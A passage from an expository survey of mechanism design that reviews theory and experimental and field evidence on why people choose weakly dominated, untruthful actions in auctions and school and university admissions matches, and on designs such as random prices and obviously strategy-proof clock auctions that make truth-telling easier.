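With partial information, 57.5 per cent of bids were truthful. In separate sessions with a first-price auction, only 6 to 19 per cent of bids equalled the bidder's value, so subjects were not simply bidding their values out of habit.

The pattern matches the theorem. In both conditions most people played best responses to one another, and the object nearly always went to the bidder who valued it most. But when values were known, a losing bidder could bid almost anything below the top value without losing money, and the price drifted away from the second-highest value. When values were private, almost any bid could have decided whether the bidder won, and the remaining errors hardly affected the price. Truthful bids were 17 points less frequent with known values than with private values, and the average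 price error was seven times as large.

The evidence is weaker than the number of auctions suggests. With only two second-price sessions, a test that compares session averages can't detect a difference (p = 0.5), though tests that treat subjects as independent do (p < 0.001). Bidders always saw the private version first, so practice or boredom within a round could also contribute to the difference. The distance in the last row counts prices both above and below the second-highest value, so it measures how far revenue was from that value and doesn't show that the seller lost money.

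Noise alone also doesn't explain how low-value bidders behave. When values are known, they often bid just below the highest value, which is riskier than bidding low and earns them nothing. Andreoni and colleagues suggest they do this out of spite, since it raises the price the winner pays. Velez and Brown point out that this pattern did not appear when values were private, and conclude that concern about other people's payoffs mattered only where the incentive to tell the truth was negligible. Beginners in Repullo's game behaved similarly, but their lie helped the co-worker instead of hurting a rival.

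Across four experiments with suitable data, Velez and Brown compared what subjects earned with what other actions would have earned them. The chosen actions did better on average in all 30 sessions, and in 28 of them even after excluding dominant actions. This supports the general tendency to choose better-paying actions, but testing payoff monotonicity in detail would require far more data. There are also clear exceptions to monotonicity, such as bidders' preference for multiples of five. In the pivotal-mechanism experiment of Cason and colleagues, one type of player chose one dominant number 51 per cent of the time and the other, equally good number only 19 per cent of the time.

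These exceptions matter less than one might expect, because Velez and Brown's results still hold under a weaker condition. Whenever a is at least as good as b, the probability of choosing a must be at least some fixed fraction of the probability of choosing b. The fraction can be one tenth or one hundredth, as long as it does not shrink to zero along the sequence, because the proofs only require that people don't stop telling the truth altogether.

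### How near to equilibrium is near enough

The theorems describe the limit of a sequence but don't specify how close to that limit play must be for their guarantees to apply. Velez and Brown presume that play must be closer to the limit when the prior is nearer to complete information.

In the auction with three possible bids, suppose that Dan thinks Carla values the object at 0 with probability 0.01 and at 10 otherwise, and that she bids her value. Bidding 0 instead of 5 now costs him 2.5 × 0.01 = 0.025 on average, so he never does so in an APME. Bidding 10 instead of 5 costs him about 2.5. Under the logit function, Dan chooses 5 ten times as often as 10 once β reaches about 0.9, but he chooses 5 ten times as often as 0 only once β reaches about 92. At a β of 0.9, he mostly avoids overbidding but still bids 0 almost as often as 5, so the change in the prior makes little difference to the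 seller.

The theory also assumes that play approaches some Nash equilibrium. It rules out certain equilibria, but it doesn't show that play will reach one of the others.

### Why learning may not remove dominated actions

Experience may not close the gap. People learn to drop a weakly dominated action only when the cases where it does worse occur, and those cases may become rarer as the other players learn too.

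In the replicator dynamic, a standard model of learning by imitation in large populations, the share of people using an action grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. So the logarithm of the ratio of b's share to a's share falls at the rate U(a) − U(b). If a weakly dominates b, only the cases in D contribute to this difference, each in proportion to how often it occurs in the rival population. Under strict dominance the rate has a positive minimum, so b dies out, but under weak dominance it goes to zero if the cases in D die out before b does.

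Take the entry game, with a large population of incumbents and another of potential entrants. Let x be the share of incumbents who plan to fight and y the share of entrants who enter. The payoffs give

dx/dt = −x(1 − x)y and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x).

The pressure against fighting is proportional to y, and entry falls whenever more than half of the incumbents plan to fight. Dividing one equation by the other shows that x(1 − x)/(1 − y) stays constant, so we can work out where each starting point leads.

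| Share planning to fight at the start | Share entering at the start | Share planning to fight in the end | Share entering in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 72% | 0% |
| 80% | 40% | 0% | 100% |

In the first row, entrants learn to stay out before incumbents learn not to fight. The share of incumbents planning to fight falls slightly and then stops falling once nobody enters, because fighting hurts them only when someone does. If at least 36 per cent of entrants had entered at the start, that share would have fallen below one half in time for entry to recover. If 1 per cent of entrants kept entering as an experiment, the share would take about 96 units of time to fall from 72 to 50 per cent, compared with about 2 if half of them entered.

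The final state in the first row is a Nash equilibrium but not an APME. Payoff-monotone incumbents plan to fight at most half the time, so entering is at least as good as staying out, and at least half of the potential entrants enter. Payoff monotonicity requires the better action to be more common, whereas the replicator dynamic only makes it grow relative to the worse one. If the worse action is more common at the start, learning may stop before the better one overtakes it. Velez and Brown leave open whether payoff-monotone learning leads to APMEs.

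Cabrales and Ponti (2000), in *Implementation, Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies and Evolutionary Dynamics*, studied this problem in a mechanism by Tomas Sjöström. The mechanism implements most social choice functions in economic settings if participants delete weakly dominated actions once and then strictly dominated ones once. It also has other sets of Nash equilibria, whose payoffs can differ greatly from those the designer wants. Cabrales and Ponti show that under monotonic dynamics, a class that includes the replicator dynamic, learning can end in any of these sets, even from starting points that are not close to them. When learning does reach the right set, it may still settle on an equilibrium with lower welfare.

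They obtained the opposite result for best-reply dynamics, in which people who revise their choice always switch to a current best response. From any starting point where every action is in use, play converges to the outcome the designer wants. In the entry game, sharing is the only best response for incumbents as long as anyone enters, so every incumbent who revises switches to sharing, however small the gain. If 80 per cent of incumbents fight and 20 per cent of entrants enter at the start, fighting falls to one half while about 12 per cent still enter, and from then on entry is profitable. The designer's success therefore depends on whether people respond to small gains as strongly as to large ones.

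Imitative learning sometimes eliminates weakly dominated actions. Bernergård and Mohlin (2019), in *Evolutionary Selection against Iteratively Weakly Dominated Strategies*, give sufficient conditions for replicator-type dynamics to eliminate actions that do not survive repeated deletion of weakly dominated actions. They apply these conditions to price competition between two firms and to first-price auctions.

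People's responses also may not keep getting sharper. The usual view is that β rises with experience and play approaches a Nash equilibrium. But *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* suggests that some games have a largest β, beyond which the logit process no longer converges well, so learning itself limits how precise players can become. Players in such a game might never be sensitive enough to abandon a lie that costs them a few cents.

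In Paul Healy's 2006 experiment, which Velez and Brown discuss, groups of five used a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism to choose the level of a public good. They played 50 rounds with fixed preferences, which gave them plenty of time to learn. The groups came close to Nash equilibria in weakly dominated actions, but Healy did not observe the equilibrium in dominant actions.

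## How often people play weakly dominated actions

Velez and Brown list laboratory experiments going back to 1980 in which subjects, like Healy's groups, kept choosing weakly dominated actions although they had a dominant one. Studies of school and career choice have since found the same behaviour outside the laboratory. Reported rates range from about one choice in ten to more than four in five, partly because researchers count different things.

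To recognise a dominated choice, a researcher has to know what the player wants. In the laboratory, the experimenter sets the payment for each outcome. Outside it, researchers look for two options that practically everyone would rank the same way, such as a university place with a scholarship and the same place without one.

### Rates in the laboratory

John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin found in 1987 that subjects in second-price auctions bid more than their values, as Zhang (2026) recounts in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*. Kagel and Levin observed dominated bids again in 1993. Subjects also bid below their values. Of the 460 bids from University of East Anglia sessions reported in *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021), 39 per cent were above the bidder's value, 18 per cent were equal to it and 42 per cent were below it. Counting bids within one token of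 the value as truthful raises the truthful share from 18 to 28 per cent.

Greg Attiyeh, Robert Franciosi and Mark Isaac found similar misreporting in pivotal mechanisms in 2000, as did Kawagoe and Mori in the experiment mentioned earlier.

People do better when they only have to rank a few options. In a 2006 experiment on school choice, Yan Chen and Tayfun Sönmez found that about 30 per cent of subjects playing pupils misreported under deferred acceptance, and more did so under top trading cycles. *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, by Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, reanalysed an even simpler task from an experiment by Shengwu Li. Four subjects each ranked four money prizes worth at most 1.25 dollars. Each subject also received a priority score from 1 to 10, and the computer went through them in order of score, giving each the remaining prize they had ranked highest. The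 dominant action was to list the prizes from most to least valuable, but 29 per cent of the 720 lists had a different order. A wrong list lowered the subject's earnings by 21 cents on average, while average earnings were 64 cents per round.

Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024), in *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, studied a rationing problem. Two teaching assistants, for example, have to share 20 hours of tutoring. Each has an ideal number of hours and loses one point for every hour above or below it. Each reports an ideal, and the mechanism divides the hours as follows:

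- If both reports are 10 or less, or both are 10 or more, each person gets 10 hours.
- Otherwise, the person whose report is closer to 10 gets the number they reported, and the other gets the rest.

Reporting one's true ideal is the unique dominant action. In the experiment, 52 subjects played 12 rounds with changing partners, and each subject knew their partner's ideal. Only 35 per cent of reports were truthful.

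### Rates in real admissions

In Israel's national match for graduate programmes in psychology, which uses a version of deferred acceptance, some programmes offer the same place with and without a scholarship, and applicants rank the two separately. The master's scholarships were worth about 2,000 to 23,000 dollars a year, carried prestige and came with no conditions. Hassidim and colleagues call a list an "obvious misrepresentation" if it puts the unfunded place above the funded one or leaves the funded one out. They could have detected this in 672 lists from 2014 and 2015, and they found it in 130 of them (19 per cent). The organisers had told applicants many times that a false list could only hurt them.

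An applicant might leave out the funded place to save effort, though the ranking software warned those who did. But saving effort can't explain the 73 lists that included both places in the wrong order.

Hungary assigns about 100,000 applicants a year to bachelor's programmes in a similar way. In 2013, a tuition waiver was worth between 2,000 and 23,000 dollars over three years, and applicants could add the funded version of a programme already on their list for free. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023), in *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, found that 11 per cent of applicants gave up the chance of a waiver. Artemov, Che and He (2023), in *Stable Matching with Mistaken Agents*, compare the Israeli and Hungarian studies with their own data from Australia, where 1,009 of 2,915 applicants (35 per cent) made the same kind of mistake.

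*Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Rees-Jones, 2016) surveyed graduating medical students from 23 US schools who had just submitted their rankings of hospital training programmes. The match is not exactly strategy-proof, but simulations suggest that at most nine applicants a year, out of at least 20,000, could gain by misreporting. Of 561 students, 17 per cent said that their list did not reflect their true preferences. Five per cent said they had ranked strategically, and two students said they had made a mistake. The remaining 11 per cent gave other reasons, often their families or the location. Economists count a wish to live near one's partner as a preference, so many of these students may have reported truthfully in that sense.

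| Setting | Observed choices | What counts as dominated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction, laboratory | 460 bids | Any bid other than the value | 82% |
| | The same bids | Any bid more than one token from the value | 72% |
| Rationing, laboratory | 624 reports | Any report other than the true ideal | 65% |
| Deferred acceptance, laboratory | Pupils' lists | Any list other than the true one | About 30% |
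| Serial dictatorship, laboratory | 720 lists | Any order other than by value | 29% |
| University admissions, Australia | 2,915 applicants | Unfunded place ranked above the identical funded one, or listed without it | 35% |
| Psychology match, Israel | 672 lists | The same | 19% |
| University admissions, Hungary | Administrative records | The same | 11% |
| Residency match, United States | 561 survey answers | Student says the list was not truthful | 17% (5% for strategic reasons) |

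### Why the rates are not comparable

The laboratory figures count every departure from the truth, but the Australian, Israeli and Hungarian figures count only errors that the scholarship reveals. They miss applicants who leave out a favourite programme because it seems out of reach, so the true rates of misreporting there are probably higher.

The tasks also differ in how often a random answer is right. Someone who ranks four prizes at random finds the correct order one time in 24, and someone who picks a report at random in the rationing game is truthful one time in 21. But an applicant who lists both versions of a programme in random order gets them right half the time. So the 19 per cent in Israel isn't clearly a better performance than the 29 per cent in the serial dictatorship.

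Most applicants submit a list only once, while laboratory subjects usually practise. Across all versions of the rationing experiment, truthful reports were about 6 percentage points more common in the second half of the rounds than in the first. What people know about one another also matters. In the auctions of Andreoni, Che and Kim, bidders were truthful less often when they knew all the values. Subjects in the rationing experiment knew each other's ideals, which gave them more opportunities to misreport safely.

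Surveys can also be inaccurate because people do not always admit to misreporting or know that they have done it. Hassidim and colleagues interviewed 53 applicants whose lists contained an obvious misrepresentation, and only 29 acknowledged it. Among 230 other respondents, only 12 wrongly said that they had made one. Rees-Jones could not check answers against applicants' lists, so the true share who ranked strategically may be higher than the 5 per cent who admitted it.

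### How many misreports had a cost

Artemov and colleagues call a misreport payoff relevant if correcting that one list, and leaving all the others unchanged, would have given the applicant a better place. Researchers can't count these misreports exactly because they don't know where the funded place belongs on the applicant's true list. In the Israeli study, Hassidim and colleagues therefore corrected each list in two ways. Moving the funded place to just above the unfunded one would have given 3 applicants a scholarship, and moving it to the top of the list would have affected 10.

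| | Detected misreports | Costly ones, lower bound | Costly ones, upper bound | Costly ones as a share of all relevant applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 130 | 3 (2%) | 10 (8%) | 0.4–1.5% |
| Australia | 1,009 | 14 (1%) | 201 (20%) | 0.5–6.9% |
| Hungary | 11% of applicants | 12.3% | 18.7% | 1.4–2.1% |

At least four out of five detected misreports thus did not harm the applicant. Artemov, Che and He (2017) had already reported in *Strategic 'Mistakes'* that most of the Australian misreports were harmless. The shares depend on which applications researchers include. For Hungary, Artemov and colleagues cite an earlier version of Shorrer and Sóvágó's study, where the mistake rate was 17 per cent and 4 to 9 per cent of the mistakes harmed the applicant. The table uses the published figures.

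These numbers measure outcomes, but whether a list was a best response depends on the chances the applicant faced when submitting it. Someone who gave up a 5 per cent chance of a scholarship and would have missed it anyway lost nothing, but did not play a best response. If 12.3 to 18.7 per cent of Hungarian mistakes were costly, the applicants who made mistakes gave up, on average, a chance of about that size. The costly mistakes lost applicants 6,600 dollars on average, so the expected loss per mistake was roughly 800 to 1,200 dollars. In Israel, each affected applicant lost at least 2,050 dollars a year, so the expected loss per mistake was at least 47 to 158 dollars a year.

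#### Whether harmless mistakes change the outcome

Artemov and colleagues ask what happens in a large admissions system if applicants make only mistakes with small expected losses. Colleges rank applicants by score, and a college is feasible for an applicant whose score is above the college's cutoff, the lowest score it admits. In a robust equilibrium, as they define it, every applicant comes arbitrarily close to the highest possible payoff once the market is large enough. They prove two results:

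- Almost all applicants may submit untruthful lists, because they can leave out or misplace any college that is almost certain to reject them.
- Almost all applicants nevertheless get their favourite feasible college, and the outcome approaches the one that truthful lists would produce.

The second result can fail in a small market, where one applicant's list can change a school's cutoff. In the earlier example, South's cutoff fell to Jana's rank when Kai left the school off his list, and if he had applied, he would have set off the chain of rejections that raised it again. In a large market, one list hardly changes the cutoffs, as long as applicants' scores and tastes vary enough and everyone tells the truth with at least some small probability. Velez and Brown's results rely on truth-telling in the same way.

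The theorem is less reassuring for Hungary, where the average expected loss was not small. In *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, an earlier version of their study, Shorrer and Sóvágó (2018) found that costly mistakes transferred waivers from richer to poorer applicants. The mistakes also increased the number of students admitted, since many poorer applicants list only funded places. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a survey of the field, also concludes that misreporting sometimes causes meaningful welfare losses.

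Harmless mistakes also mislead anyone who reads the lists as a record of what applicants want. Artemov and colleagues simulated a reform that opened selective colleges to applicants who had left them off their lists as hopeless. Predicting the new assignment from the old lists put 40 per cent of applicants in the wrong place. Estimating preferences on the assumption that applicants had ranked their favourites truthfully reduced the error to 25 per cent. Assuming only that each applicant had received their favourite feasible college reduced it to 4.5 per cent.

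### Misreports as best responses

People may play a dominated action because the cases in which it does worse are impossible or very unlikely. The rationing experiment provides the best evidence for this, since the researchers could compare each report with the partner's actual report.

| Rationing game, direct mechanism | Share |
|---|---|
| Reports that were truthful | 35.3% |
| Reports that were best responses to the partner's report | 71.3% |
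| Pairs in which both reported truthfully | 14.1% |
| Pairs in a Nash equilibrium | 47.4% |
| Pairs with the intended division of hours | 48.7% |

Reports were best responses twice as often as they were truthful. Random reports would have produced a Nash equilibrium in only about 12 per cent of pairs. When the two ideals were 3 and 4 hours, each subject got 10 hours from any report between 0 and 10, as long as the partner reported 10 or less. In these rounds and those with the roles reversed, only 24 per cent of reports were truthful, but 79 per cent of pairs reached the intended division.

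In another version of the game, some subjects saw their partner's final report before choosing their own. They played a best response 86 per cent of the time but told the truth, which was the dominant report, only 37 per cent of the time. They still favoured the truth over each alternative. In the statistical model that Brown, Stephenson and Velez fitted to these choices, the truthful report was about five times as likely as any other report that paid the same. Subjects chose the other best responses more often in total because there were often many of them.

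In the field, applicants misreport more when they have less to lose by it. In 2012 the Hungarian government sharply cut the number of waivers in business and economics, law and the social sciences, but left other fields largely unaffected. Shorrer and Sóvágó compared the two groups of fields and found that the cut more than quadrupled the rate of mistakes. They also compared programmes on the same applicant's list and found more mistakes where waivers were harder to get. *Dominated choices under deferred acceptance mechanism* (Shorrer and Sóvágó, 2024) confirms the effect.

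Differences in ability cannot produce the second pattern, since the same person ranked all the programmes. The serial dictatorship experiment also varied only the applicant's prospects, because a computer assigned the priority scores at random. In a linear fit, the misreport rate falls from 45 per cent at the lowest score to 11 per cent at the highest. Subjects with the lowest score usually got whichever prize the others had left, so the order of their list rarely mattered. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) reports that individuals' choices also varied with their scores, with the same person playing a dominant action at some scores and a dominated one at others.

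But this explanation doesn't cover mistakes with large expected losses. Shorrer and Sóvágó suggest that many Hungarian applicants were too pessimistic, or too sure of their forecasts. Their lists may have been nearly best responses to their beliefs, but equilibrium also requires those beliefs to be correct. The explanation also fails for the misreports at the highest priority scores, since those subjects had the most to lose.

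### Not recognising the dominant action

Others may misreport because they do not see that telling the truth is dominant. Zhang gives an example of how much reasoning this can take. Suppose an object in a second-price auction is worth $3.50 to you. You may bid any whole number of dollars up to $7, and nobody gets the object if two people tie for the top bid. Your dominant bid is $4. To see that it is better than a bid of $7, you have to work out what happens if the highest rival bid is $4, $5 or $6. In each case, a bid of $7 wins at a price above $3.50, while a bid of $4 wins nothing. Economists call this contingent reasoning because it compares two actions separately in each possible case.

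A person who looks only at the range of possible results will not see the advantage of reporting truthfully. In the rationing game, someone whose ideal is 5 hours gets between 15 and 20 points whether they report 4 or 5. Reporting 5 earns more only if the partner reports 16 or more, and then only by one point.

Israeli applicants' explanations of their lists suggest this kind of misunderstanding. The most common reasons they gave for misreporting were that their chances were slim or that they wanted to improve them, although the order of a list cannot improve anyone's chances of admission. Only three said they had misunderstood or mistrusted the system. In a survey after the 2014 match, 18 per cent of respondents thought there was a strategic advantage in ranking programmes that were more likely to admit them, and most of them could not say why. Another 21 per cent correctly said there was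 no advantage but could not explain why either.

In *The mechanism is truthful, Why aren't you?*, Hassidim, Marciano and colleagues review evidence from several countries and find that people misreport more often if they have lower cognitive ability or expect stronger competition. These factors are hard to separate in admissions data because weaker students usually face worse odds. In the Israeli match, applicants whom no programme would accept were about twice as likely to misreport as the rest. The published version of the Israeli study, *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, also finds more misreporting among weaker applicants.

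The link between misreporting and poor odds could therefore also come from misunderstanding. An applicant who wrongly believes that a hopeless first choice wastes a place on the list will demote it when the odds are poor, as will an applicant who knows that the order does not matter. At moderate odds, an informed applicant would rank truthfully, while a confused one might still play safe. Hungarian applicants who gave up, on average, a chance of more than one in ten behaved more like the confused applicant.

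### Wanting something else

An action that is dominated when only money counts may not be dominated given everything the player cares about. Spite, which Andreoni, Che and Kim suspected in their auctions, can lead people to bid above value. But spite cannot explain why 42 per cent of bids at East Anglia were below value, since a low bid can only reduce the price a rival pays. Generosity or hope of a returned favour could explain the dominated lie in the workers' experiment of Brown, Park and Velez.

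In admissions, an applicant might want to leave a tuition waiver to someone who needs it more. Richer Hungarian applicants made more mistakes, and their costly mistakes benefited poorer applicants. Shorrer and Sóvágó acknowledge that calling these choices mistakes assumes that applicants care only about their own place. But generosity does not easily explain why mistakes quadrupled when waivers became scarce. Giving up a waiver helps somebody else only if the applicant would otherwise have won it, so scarcity makes the sacrifice and the benefit less likely in the same proportion and leaves the tradeoff between them unchanged.

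A dislike of scholarships, perhaps for fear of hidden obligations, is not a good explanation either. Of the 289 Israeli lists that included at least two programmes with both funded and unfunded places, 24 ranked the funded place higher for one programme but not for another. The organisers also kept the lists secret, so applicants could not use them to impress a programme by appearing not to need the money.

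#### Fear of disappointment

Loss aversion is a more serious candidate explanation, because it predicts that people will misreport when their odds are poor. A loss-averse person feels a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. In a simple version, the person compares what they get with what they might have got, so listing an option they are unlikely to get exposes them to a feeling of loss.

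Suppose a scholarship is worth 10 to an applicant who has a 10 per cent chance of winning it, and that losses weigh three times as much as gains. Listing the scholarship has three effects on the applicant's expected payoff:

- The scholarship itself adds 0.1 × 10 = 1.
- The pleasure of winning, compared with the 90 per cent chance of getting nothing, adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.9.
- The disappointment of missing out, compared with the 10 per cent chance of winning, subtracts 3 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 2.7.

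The total is −0.8, so the applicant would rather leave the scholarship off the list and expect nothing. With these weights, the scholarship is worth listing only if the chance of winning is above one half. For such an applicant the truthful list is not dominant, and the misreport is deliberate.

Both loss aversion and misunderstanding can explain why applicants pass up a moderate chance of a valuable scholarship. Loss-averse applicants would still leave out the scholarship if they understood the mechanism, whereas confused ones would stop misreporting. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues found in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* that subjects whose understanding of strategy-proofness was above a certain threshold played the dominant action at very high rates. This favours misunderstanding as the explanation, although people who understand the mechanism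 may also differ from others in how they feel about losses.

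## Changes that make dominated actions costly or easier to recognise

Some people misreport because they have almost nothing to lose by it. A designer can address this by changing the rules so that every dominated action carries an expected loss. Others misreport because they do not recognise that telling the truth is the dominant action. In that case the designer can leave the payoffs alone and change how people make the choice.

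### Adding a random price

Carla values the object at 10 and Dan values it at 6. In a second-price auction, Carla can bid 0 and let Dan outbid her because neither ever faces a price at which a different bid would be better. Suppose the seller accepts only bids from 0 to 10 and adds one rule. With a small probability e for each bidder, the seller calls off the auction and offers the object to that bidder alone, at a price between 0 and 10, with all prices equally likely. The bidder buys if their bid is at least the price.

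If Dan bids 8, the random price falls between 6 and 8 with probability 0.2, and he then overpays by 1 on average. The extra rule therefore costs him 0.2e in expectation. In general, a bid of b costs a bidder with value v an expected

e(b − v)²/20,

whether b is too high or too low. In the auction itself the truth is never worse than any other bid, so with the extra rule it is strictly better than every other bid, whatever the rival does. Truth-telling is now strictly dominant, and truthful bidding is the only Nash equilibrium. Bidding 0 would cost Carla 5e, and bidding 10 would cost Dan 0.8e. An interior prior also puts bidders at risk, but only if their rivals' bids vary with their values. The random price works even if the rivals collude.

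The drawback is that the seller sometimes allocates the object badly. If both bidders are truthful, Carla normally wins and pays 6. When the seller makes the random offer to Carla, she buys at an average price of 5. When the seller makes it to Dan, he buys 60 per cent of the time, at an average price of 3, and otherwise nobody gets the object. The rule lowers expected revenue by 5.2e and the expected value of the allocation by 6.4e. By choosing a small enough e, the seller can bring the probability of the right outcome as close to 1 as desired. This is virtual implementation, as in Abreu and Matsushima, but it needs only one round of eliminating dominated actions.

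A similar rule works in Repullo's example. For each worker, with probability e, the staffer ignores the co-worker's report and assumes the co-worker is the opposite of what this worker reported. A worker who reports "beginner" then gets the outcome for a beginner paired with an expert, which is worth 4 to a beginner and 0 to an expert. A worker who reports "expert" gets the outcome for an expert paired with a beginner, which is worth 2 to either type. Beginners therefore lose 2e by lying. The impossibility results for this example do not apply to this rule, because they cover only exact implementation.

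#### Why a small penalty may not be enough

A small probability e keeps the outcome nearly right, but it also keeps the penalty for dominated bids small. At e = 0.01, overbidding by 2 costs Dan 0.002, and bidding 0 costs Carla 0.05. Such small penalties also make learning slow. In the replicator dynamic, the ratio of people who bid 8 to people who bid 6 would fall steadily instead of stalling, but if the 0.002 were the only loss from overbidding, the ratio would take about 1,150 units of time to fall by a factor of ten.

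In the workers' experiment, beginners still lied roughly two thirds of the time when a lie cost them 5.4 cents on average. The staffer's new rule imposes the same expected cost at e = 0.027. Raising it to 50 cents would require e = 0.25, and the staffer would then ignore one worker's report in half of all rounds. Brown, Park and Velez changed behaviour far more by labelling misreports as explicit lies, without changing payments.

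People may also fail to find an action that is strictly dominant. Economists often use the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, which relies on a random price alone, to learn how much an object is worth to someone. Zhang describes it as a second-price auction with a single bidder and cites an experiment by Timothy Cason and Charles Plott in which subjects named a price for a card they knew to be worth two dollars. Five out of six named the wrong price on their first decision. Larger losses can still help people avoid dominated actions. Zhang also cites Georganas, Levin and McGee, who found that changing the payoffs from dominated bids sharply altered behaviour in sealed-bid second-price auctions.

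### Making dominance obvious

A 2018 experiment by Alex Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek suggests that experience with a mechanism isn't enough to make everyone report truthfully. They paid medical students who had recently gone through the US residency match according to how they did in a laboratory version of it. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) reports that 23 per cent submitted untruthful lists, and concludes that a good incentive is often not enough because participants must be able to see it for themselves.

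*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) defines precisely when a dominant strategy is easy to recognise. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at every point where the player might first depart from it, the worst possible result of following it is at least as good as the best possible result of departing. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every type of every participant has such a strategy.

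In an ascending clock auction, the price rises in small steps and each bidder may quit at any time. The last bidder left gets the object at the current price. The table compares this auction with a sealed-bid second-price auction for a bidder who values the object at 10.

| Decision | Worst result of the dominant strategy | Best result of departing from it |
|---|---|---|
| Clock shows 7: stay, or quit now | 0 | 0, by quitting |
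| Clock shows 11: quit, or stay | 0 | 0, if a rival stays longer |
| Sealed bid: 10, or 11 | 0 | Almost 10, if all rivals bid close to 0 |

In an ascending clock auction, a bidder can see at every price that they can't gain by deviating from the strategy of staying in until the price reaches their value. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, a bidder who values the item at 10 might win a bargain with a bid of 11 if rival bids are low, and might win nothing with a bid of 10 if they are high. To see that 10 is still the better bid, the bidder has to notice that it would have won the same bargain against the same low bids.

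Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a person can recognise it as dominant knowing only the possible results of each action, and not which results different actions would give against the same behaviour by others. To such a bidder, a second-price auction looks the same as a third-price auction, where the winner pays the third-highest bid. In both, a bidder either wins and pays no more than their bid, or loses and pays nothing. Bidding above one's value can be a good idea in the third-price auction, so the bidder can't rule it out in the second-price auction.

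Li also proves that obviously strategy-proof mechanisms are those a designer can run using only promises that each participant could tell had been broken. A seller who collects sealed bids could invent a rival bid just below the winner's and charge that amount. In a clock auction, a bidder who follows the obviously dominant strategy never pays more than their value, even if the seller invents the rivals.

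#### What obviousness leaves in place

Obvious dominance is still a form of weak dominance, so the bad equilibria remain. If Carla expects Dan to stay until the price passes 10, she loses nothing by quitting at once, and if she does, Dan wins and pays almost nothing. The clock makes it easier for her to see that staying is safe, but she still has no reason to stay.

Some rules also have no obviously strategy-proof mechanism. Li shows this for top trading cycles with three or more participants. Li also shows that in an obviously strategy-proof mechanism, no group can depart from the dominant strategies in a way that makes every member strictly better off, so the staffer's rule in Repullo's example has no such mechanism either. Suppose some mechanism carried out that rule. If two beginners both acted as experts, each would get 4 instead of 2. One of them would have to be the first to depart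 from the beginners' strategy. At that point, departing could lead to 4, but following the strategy would lead to only 2 if the co-worker also behaved as a beginner. The beginners' strategy would therefore not be obviously dominant.

### Li's experiment

Li tested three pairs of mechanisms with 144 students at Ohio State University. Within each pair, the two mechanisms give the same outcome if everyone plays a dominant strategy, but only one is obviously strategy-proof. The students played in fixed groups of four, and 18 groups played each mechanism for ten rounds.

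- In the first pair, subjects bid for a money prize in a second-price or clock auction.
- The second pair added a random surcharge of up to 3 dollars, which the winner had to beat and which nobody knew until the end. Li included it because subjects might know ordinary clock auctions from elsewhere.
- In the third pair, subjects either submitted ranked lists of four prizes or took turns picking from the prizes that were left.

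For the auctions, the table gives the average distance between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. For the prizes, it gives the share of games that did not end in the dominant-strategy outcome.

| | Rounds | Sealed bids or lists | Clock or taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Auction with surcharge | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
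| | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Four prizes | 1–5 | 43.3% | 7.8% |
| | 6–10 | 28.9% | 6.7% |

Every difference between the last two columns is statistically significant, and most are large. If everyone had played the dominant strategy, the winner of an ordinary auction would have earned about 4 dollars, so the pricing errors with sealed bids exceeded that profit.

Li then repeated the third pair with 404 other students, who played only once for prizes twelve times as large. With lists, 40 per cent of games missed the dominant-strategy outcome, compared with 8 per cent when students took turns. In the first round of the original experiment, the rates were 44 and 17 per cent, and neither change was significant. In this task, making mistakes much more costly did little to reduce errors with lists, whereas the simpler procedure of taking turns removed most of them.

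### Which part of the clock helps?

Besides making truthful bidding obviously dominant, clock auctions let bidders watch the price rise and, in Li's version, see how many rivals remain. Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch separated these features in an experiment published in 2022, which repeated Li's two auctions in Berlin and added intermediate formats. In one, which Zhang calls the passive clock, bidders submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock rise, with each bidder dropping out automatically at their own bid. This is still a sealed-bid auction, so truthful bidding is not obviously dominant.

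The table shows how much each step contributed to the total reduction in bidding errors after the first three rounds.

| Step | Truth becomes obviously dominant? | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Bidders submit sealed bids and then watch a clock | No | About half |
| Bidders decide live on the clock instead | Yes | 12%, not significant |
| Live bidders also see how many rivals remain | It already is | Almost 40% |

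The step that makes truth-telling obviously dominant contributed least. In the first round, bidders on a live clock bid much closer to their values than the others did, but those who had watched a passive clock caught up by the second round. Without any clock, about 40 per cent of bids eventually exceeded the bidder's value by more than one euro, compared with fewer than 20 per cent in each of the other formats.

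Part of the explanation may be that a live clock makes the loss look larger at the moment of decision. Suppose your value is 6 and your only rival is equally likely to bid any amount from 0 to 10. If you plan in advance, bidding 8 instead of 7 matters only if the rival's bid falls between 7 and 8. This has probability 0.1, and you then lose 1.5 on average, so the expected loss is 0.15. If you are on a live clock at 7 and the rival is still in, the chance that the rival quits before 8 is one third, so staying until 8 has an expected loss of 0.5. At 9, staying until 10 has an expected loss of 3.5, compared with 0.35 when you plan it in advance. Each plan has the same payoffs in both auctions, but on the clock you decide only after the rival has stayed in past the lower prices, where the higher bid would have made no difference.

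#### Comparing neighbouring bids

Zhang proposes a different reason why clocks help. In the earlier example with an object worth 3.50 dollars, you had to think through three rival bids to see that 4, the dominant bid, is better than 7. Comparing neighbouring bids is easier because they lead to different results in only one case. Bids of 3 and 4 differ only if the highest rival bid is 3, in which case bidding 4 earns 50 cents. Bids of 4 and 5 differ only if it is 4, in which case bidding 5 loses 50 cents.

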